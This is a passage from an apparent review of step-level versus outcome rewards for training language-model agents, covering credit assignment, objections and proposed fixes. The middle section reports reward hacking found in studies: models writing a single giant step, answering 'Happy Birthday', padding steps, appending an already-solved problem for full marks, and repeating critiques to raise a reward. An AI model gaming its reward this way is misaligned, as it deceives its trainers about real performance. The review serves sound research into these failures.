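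Even a perfect record of what an agent wrote and read may not show which actions helped. Zhang proves this with an abstract example. In a concrete version, an agent uses tool A when a server is busy and tool B when it is quiet, and it always succeeds. The server is busy half the time, but the log doesn't record its state. A might always work while B fails when the server is busy, or B might always work while A fails when the server is quiet. The logs are identical in both cases, but the success rate from always using A would be 50 percentage points higher than from always using B in the first case and 50 points lower in the second.

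Researchers can compare two tools by restoring the exact situation before the call and trying each one. They have to restore the server's state as well as the text, because the server may have changed. Restoring the server is easy in a simulated shop and often impossible on the live internet.

### The case against step scores

The most obvious objection is that human labels are slow to collect and the automatic alternatives need extra computation. *TAMTRL* (2026) notes that training takes more computation with methods that sample continuations, test alternative actions or use a separate model as a judge.

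A more serious objection is that the language model learns to exploit errors in the step scorer during training. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes several cases. One way of calculating credit penalised solutions with more steps more heavily, so the model learned to write a single very long step. In another case, it wrote replies such as "Happy Birthday" instead of solutions.

*ScalePRM* (2025) found the opposite as well. When the average step score counted for 40% of the reward, the model kept adding steps. In other experiments, the model failed the given problem, then appended a different problem that was already solved, and received full marks. Training with an outcome reward model also collapsed, but only after 400 smooth updates, whereas training with step-level models reached a perfect but meaningless reward within 100 updates.

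Human feedback doesn't prevent this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critique, which raised this reward while its final judgments got worse.

The strongest argument against step scores is that outcome rewards alone can work very well. Zhang gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that learned long chains of reasoning from rewards for correct answers. It wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so a single right-or-wrong reward per answer was enough to train answers of that length.

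*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the run. This suggests that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a model only to predict whether solutions are correct also makes it better at checking their steps, much as Uesato and colleagues found.

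### Replies and current evidence

A polynomial factor matters more when people give the feedback. If the factor equalled the number of turns, a 100-turn task would need up to 100 times as many outcome labels, which a program can often supply but a person can't. A model can also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, so correct final answers don't settle whether step feedback is worthwhile.

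Some researchers respond to exploitation by changing how they combine the scores. *Stop Summation* uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, so a model can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones. As with robots, using the minimum can still reward stopping early, which is a good reason to keep checking the final answer too. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns against using a learned step scorer as the main reward.

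Others replace the learned scorer with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against formal rules about what kind of output it should produce. These checks need no step labels and are harder to exploit, but a step with the right form can still be a bad idea. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps using Lean, a system for checking formal proofs, then trains a model on those labels to judge proofs written in ordinary language. The labels are more reliable than labels from a language model, but the trained model can still make mistakes.

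For agents whose results can be checked automatically, the evidence suggests that combining step scores with the final result, as iStar and the adaptive method do, works better than using either alone. There is less evidence for human preferences, where no program can check which answer is better. Yin and colleagues' segment rewards are the most promising result there, because they improved three language models using only ordinary human comparisons. A useful next test would compare the learned scores with the segments that people mark as having decided their preferences.
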